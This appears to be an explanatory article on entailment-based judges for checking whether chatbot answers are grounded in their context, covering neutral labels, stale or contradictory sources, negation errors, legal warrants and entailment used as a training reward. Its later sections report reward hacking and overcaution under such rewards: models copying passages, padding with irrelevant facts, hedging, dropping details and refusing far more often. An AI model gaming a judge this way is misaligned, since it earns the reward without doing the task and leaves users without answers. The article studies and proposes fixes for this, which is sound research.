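Suppose a patient asks whether Dr Osei speaks Spanish, and the website only gives the opening hours and says that Dr Osei treats children. Here are four possible sentences in the chatbot's reply:

| Sentence | Label | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei may speak Spanish. | Neutral, or entailment if "may" only means that nothing rules it out | Judge the claim without the hedge and record the hedge separately |
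| You should call before you come. | Neutral, because advice isn't true or false | Check the reason for the advice |
| Would you like an appointment? | Neutral | Leave it out of the score, but check anything it takes for granted |
| The website doesn't say which languages Dr Osei speaks. | Neutral, because no sentence on the website says so | Search the whole context to confirm that the information is missing |

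If the judge counts every neutral sentence as a failure, the last sentence, which is the most honest reply, fails along with an invented answer. But if the judge ignores sentences that make no claim, a chatbot can get a perfect score without giving any useful answers.

Taranukhin and Shwartz avoid this by scoring what a response does separately from what it claims. A response can answer, narrow a claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain or correct a false assumption, and a good one may do several of these. For instance, a legal chatbot might explain how to file a case but decline to give the deadline until it knows the jurisdiction. It would get only limited credit for refusing everything if it could have given a narrower answer, and no credit for stating an unsupported deadline as settled law.

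### False and contradictory contexts

If a clinic's website still lists last year's opening hours, a reply that repeats them is labelled supported, while a reply with the current hours is labelled contradicted even though it is right. Both labels correctly describe how the replies relate to the website, so the fix is to check whether the website is up to date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when users can justifiably rely on an AI system, treats checks of a source's status, freshness and authority as separate from checking whether it supports a claim.

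Other contexts contradict themselves. If one page lists the clinic's closing time as 5 pm and another lists it as 6 pm, a judge that looks for the best supporting sentence will accept either time. A developer can look for such conflicts before judging the response and show the user both passages, but the search will miss some. Liu and colleagues tested judges on documents into which other researchers had inserted contradictions, and the decision model Jev missed 49% of the contradictory documents. Even GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of only 77.1% on a larger set that also included contradictory reasoning.

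### Supported but misleading

Suppose a clinic's website says that it is open Monday to Friday and, further down, that it closes for the first two weeks of August. In late July, a patient asks the chatbot about coming in the following week. It replies, "The clinic is open Monday to Friday." A judge can find a sentence on the website that entails this reply, but the clinic will be closed when the patient arrives.

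The check is whether the context entails the response, so a response isn't penalized for leaving something out. To catch an omission, a developer can reverse the comparison, using the response as the premise and a fact the patient needs, such as the August closure, as the hypothesis. A neutral label then means the response left the fact out. Someone still has to decide which facts the patient needs, since a short answer to a simple question should leave out most of the website.

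### Can judges handle "not"?

Adding "not" to a supported claim should usually make it contradicted, and adding it to a contradicted claim should usually make it supported. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether judges follow this change:

1. They took responses with and without hallucinations from three existing datasets.
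2. GPT-4o added "not" once to each response, so that a correct response became a hallucination or the other way around.
3. Three GPT-4o judges, set to different levels of randomness, checked the new sentences and labels. Only 1,950 of 6,257 pairs passed every check, and the researchers then read these themselves.
4. Four small language models judged both versions.

These are the models' accuracies before and after the negation on one of the three datasets, where half of the responses were hallucinations:

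| Model | Answers to questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3% → 49.5% | 61.5% → 49.8% | 47.5% → 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.5% → 55.3% | 78.3% → 45.0% | 66.0% → 51.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% → 52.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 59.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.3% → 27.8% | 74.3% → 51.5% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

After the negation, no model did much better than guessing. The models called most of the negated responses hallucinations, together flagging 82% of the actual hallucinations but accepting only 14% of the correct responses. This resembles the shortcut in SNLI, where "not" is a cue for contradiction.

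Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, though. Negation swaps entailment and contradiction but usually leaves a neutral claim neutral. A website that doesn't mention languages supports neither "Dr Osei speaks Spanish" nor "Dr Osei does not speak Spanish". Seo and colleagues used only two labels and told GPT-4o to make the negated response agree with real-world facts. A negated response could therefore count as correct because it was true, even if the context didn't support it.

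They also tried several fixes, but none worked reliably. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B still scored 73.3% before the negation and 50.8% after it. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor editing the facts stored in the model helped consistently. All four models are small and old by late 2026, so the best current judges may do much better. A developer can test a judge by negating claims whose correct verdicts are known and checking that the judge's verdicts change as they should.

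### When a claim needs more than a matching passage

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that support from a passage isn't enough in law. In their main example, a user has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot says yes and cites a real rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. But the next part of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The cited passage entails the sentence "The rule says 30 days", so a judge that checks only this sentence would accept it. A user who asks on day 40 might give up on an appeal they could still file.

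For Taranukhin and Shwartz, a legal claim needs a warrant, meaning an authority that licenses it. The authority has to exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and have the legal force that the response gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, is a real source but not binding law. They propose seven labels, which match the NLI labels only roughly:

| Proposed label | When it applies | Nearest NLI label |
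|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the case meets its conditions | Entailment |
| Inferential support | The claim follows through an explicit legal step, such as a definition | Entailment |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | Neutral |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim | Contradiction |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | Neutral |
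| Out of scope | The source is for another place, date or kind of case | None |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the question | None |

A defender of NLI can reply that entailment only compares two texts and was never meant to measure authority, and that in the appeal example the developer gave the judge the wrong texts. If the premise includes both parts of the rule and states that the user's opponent was a federal agency, it contradicts "You have 30 days to appeal". The developer can also add the date and jurisdiction of each source to the premise.

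This defends the label well, but it doesn't justify a legal tool that treats "supported" as "safe to rely on". Such a tool also needs a way to find the second part of the rule and establish that the source is current and binding. Taranukhin and Shwartz don't reject entailment, since support is one of their conditions for a warrant.

Their evidence is limited so far. They wrote six difficult prompts and three answers to each, and labeled 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. This tests whether people can apply the labels but doesn't measure how often real systems make such errors. They say their case would be weaker if the extra labels rarely changed evaluation results. The labels also take a lot of expert time, an estimated 125 to 250 hours for a first benchmark of 250 prompts.

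### Entailment as a reward

Developers can also use verdicts to train the model that writes the responses. If they use the judge as a filter, they remove training examples whose response the context doesn't entail. If they use it as a reward, the model writes new responses during training, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* describes a 2018 summarization model trained with an entailment score as a reward.

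Roit and colleagues compared a filter with a reward on XSum's news summaries. For each summary, the reward was

(1 − α) log P(entailment) + α log(p₀ / p₁)

P(entailment) is the NLI model's probability that the article entails the summary. p₀ is the probability that the original summarization model gives to the summary, and p₁ is the probability that the model in training gives to it. The second part penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, which had already learned to write good summaries. A larger α makes this penalty stronger. These are the results for their largest model:

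| Training | Entailed according to the NLI model | Supported according to people | Important content according to people | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The reward worked much better than the filter. People were far stricter than the NLI model, but the gap between their scores was about the same before and after training. With α at 0.1, the NLI model's score rose by 31 percentage points and the human score by 29. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore real, rather than a result of the trained model exploiting the NLI model's errors.

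The summaries also became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 changes that reversed the NLI model's verdict during training with the stronger penalty. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". People preferred the shorter summaries on average, so dropping doubtful details was mostly an improvement. But the smallest model they trained shortened its summaries too much, to about half the length of the journalists'.

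### Copying, padding and refusing

Longer answers give a model more ways to satisfy the judge without becoming more useful. The simplest is to copy, since a copied sentence is almost always supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and used the share of supported sentences as the reward. This reward is equal to

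sₐ + ρ(s꜀ − sₐ)

where ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, s꜀ is the share of copied sentences that the judge accepts, and sₐ is the share it accepts of those the model wrote itself. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the others (invented numbers). If the model copies a fifth of its sentences, the reward is 0.916. If it copies four fifths, the reward rises to 0.964, although its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

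Pham and colleagues also tried two common defences, a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one that Roit and colleagues used, and a penalty for copying. These are their results for Qwen3.5 9B on one set of questions. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
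|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| With a penalty for moving away | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

With the reward alone, the model got an almost perfect score for very short, mostly copied answers. Its answers contained 27.6% of the expected facts, down from 45.5%. Each penalty reduced the copying but led to more refusals and empty sentences. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) tested a reward for length to discourage copying, but it made no significant difference to performance.

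Training a model to copy makes sense where users want exact quotations. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes models trained to prefer answers that copy heavily from the context, so that they follow it even when it conflicts with what they learned earlier.

A model can also pad its answer with true statements that don't help. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used web search results as the context. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded Llama 3.1 8B only for the share of its claims that were supported, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but GPT-4o rated its answers better than the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported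 claims made the answers more detailed but less relevant, and GPT-4o rated them better than the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

Models can also avoid a judge's penalties by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, limits this by reducing the reward for excessive hedging. It allows one hedge per 90 words, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by about 39%.

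*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers made small reasoning models more likely to reach a correct answer through reasoning that was unfaithful to the context. It proposes rewarding the individual steps as well. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly describes a reward that adds the average factuality of the steps to the score for the answer.

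### Rewards that are harder to game

The most effective fixes changed what earns the reward instead of adding a penalty for each unwanted behavior. For Leon Wildes and similar questions, the fix was a second judge that compared each answer with the original model's answer and gave extra reward to the better one. With this change, 68.1% of claims were supported, almost as many as without the second judge, and GPT-4o rated the new answers better 54.4% of the time.

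*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward. A response gets 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. Padding can't raise this reward, because extra true statements don't make up for a false one. Neutral claims and "I don't know" don't lower it. In biographies, Qwen3 8B went from 30.0 claims per response to 13.6 after training, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false claims.

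The model refused to answer 55.2% of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But this reward also led the model to write very short, uninformative responses when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak.

A developer can also set the reward for a refusal directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 100, when it is more than about 99% sure.

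Pham and colleagues instead reward individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the model didn't copy it, it says more than the question does, and the passages support it. During training, they compare each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote for the same question. In the usual method, every sentence gets the score of the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a good answer is rewarded too.

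They tested this on four models and five sets of questions. Among sentences the models wrote themselves, the error rate fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. The method didn't increase copying, empty sentences or refusals in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

These results are fairly convincing because the errors were measured with a different judge from the one used for rewards. People also checked answers from one of the models and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2%. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports a larger relative improvement, with the hallucination rate falling from 2.8% to 0.6%. But its developers used the same entailment-based judge for rewards and measurement, so some of the improvement may come from the model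 adapting to that judge. They also had to add penalties for repetition and unnatural writing when these problems appeared during training.

The sentence-level reward gives no credit for refusals, so the models learned to refuse less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, a judge preferred the original model's refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for refusing when the passages don't answer the question.
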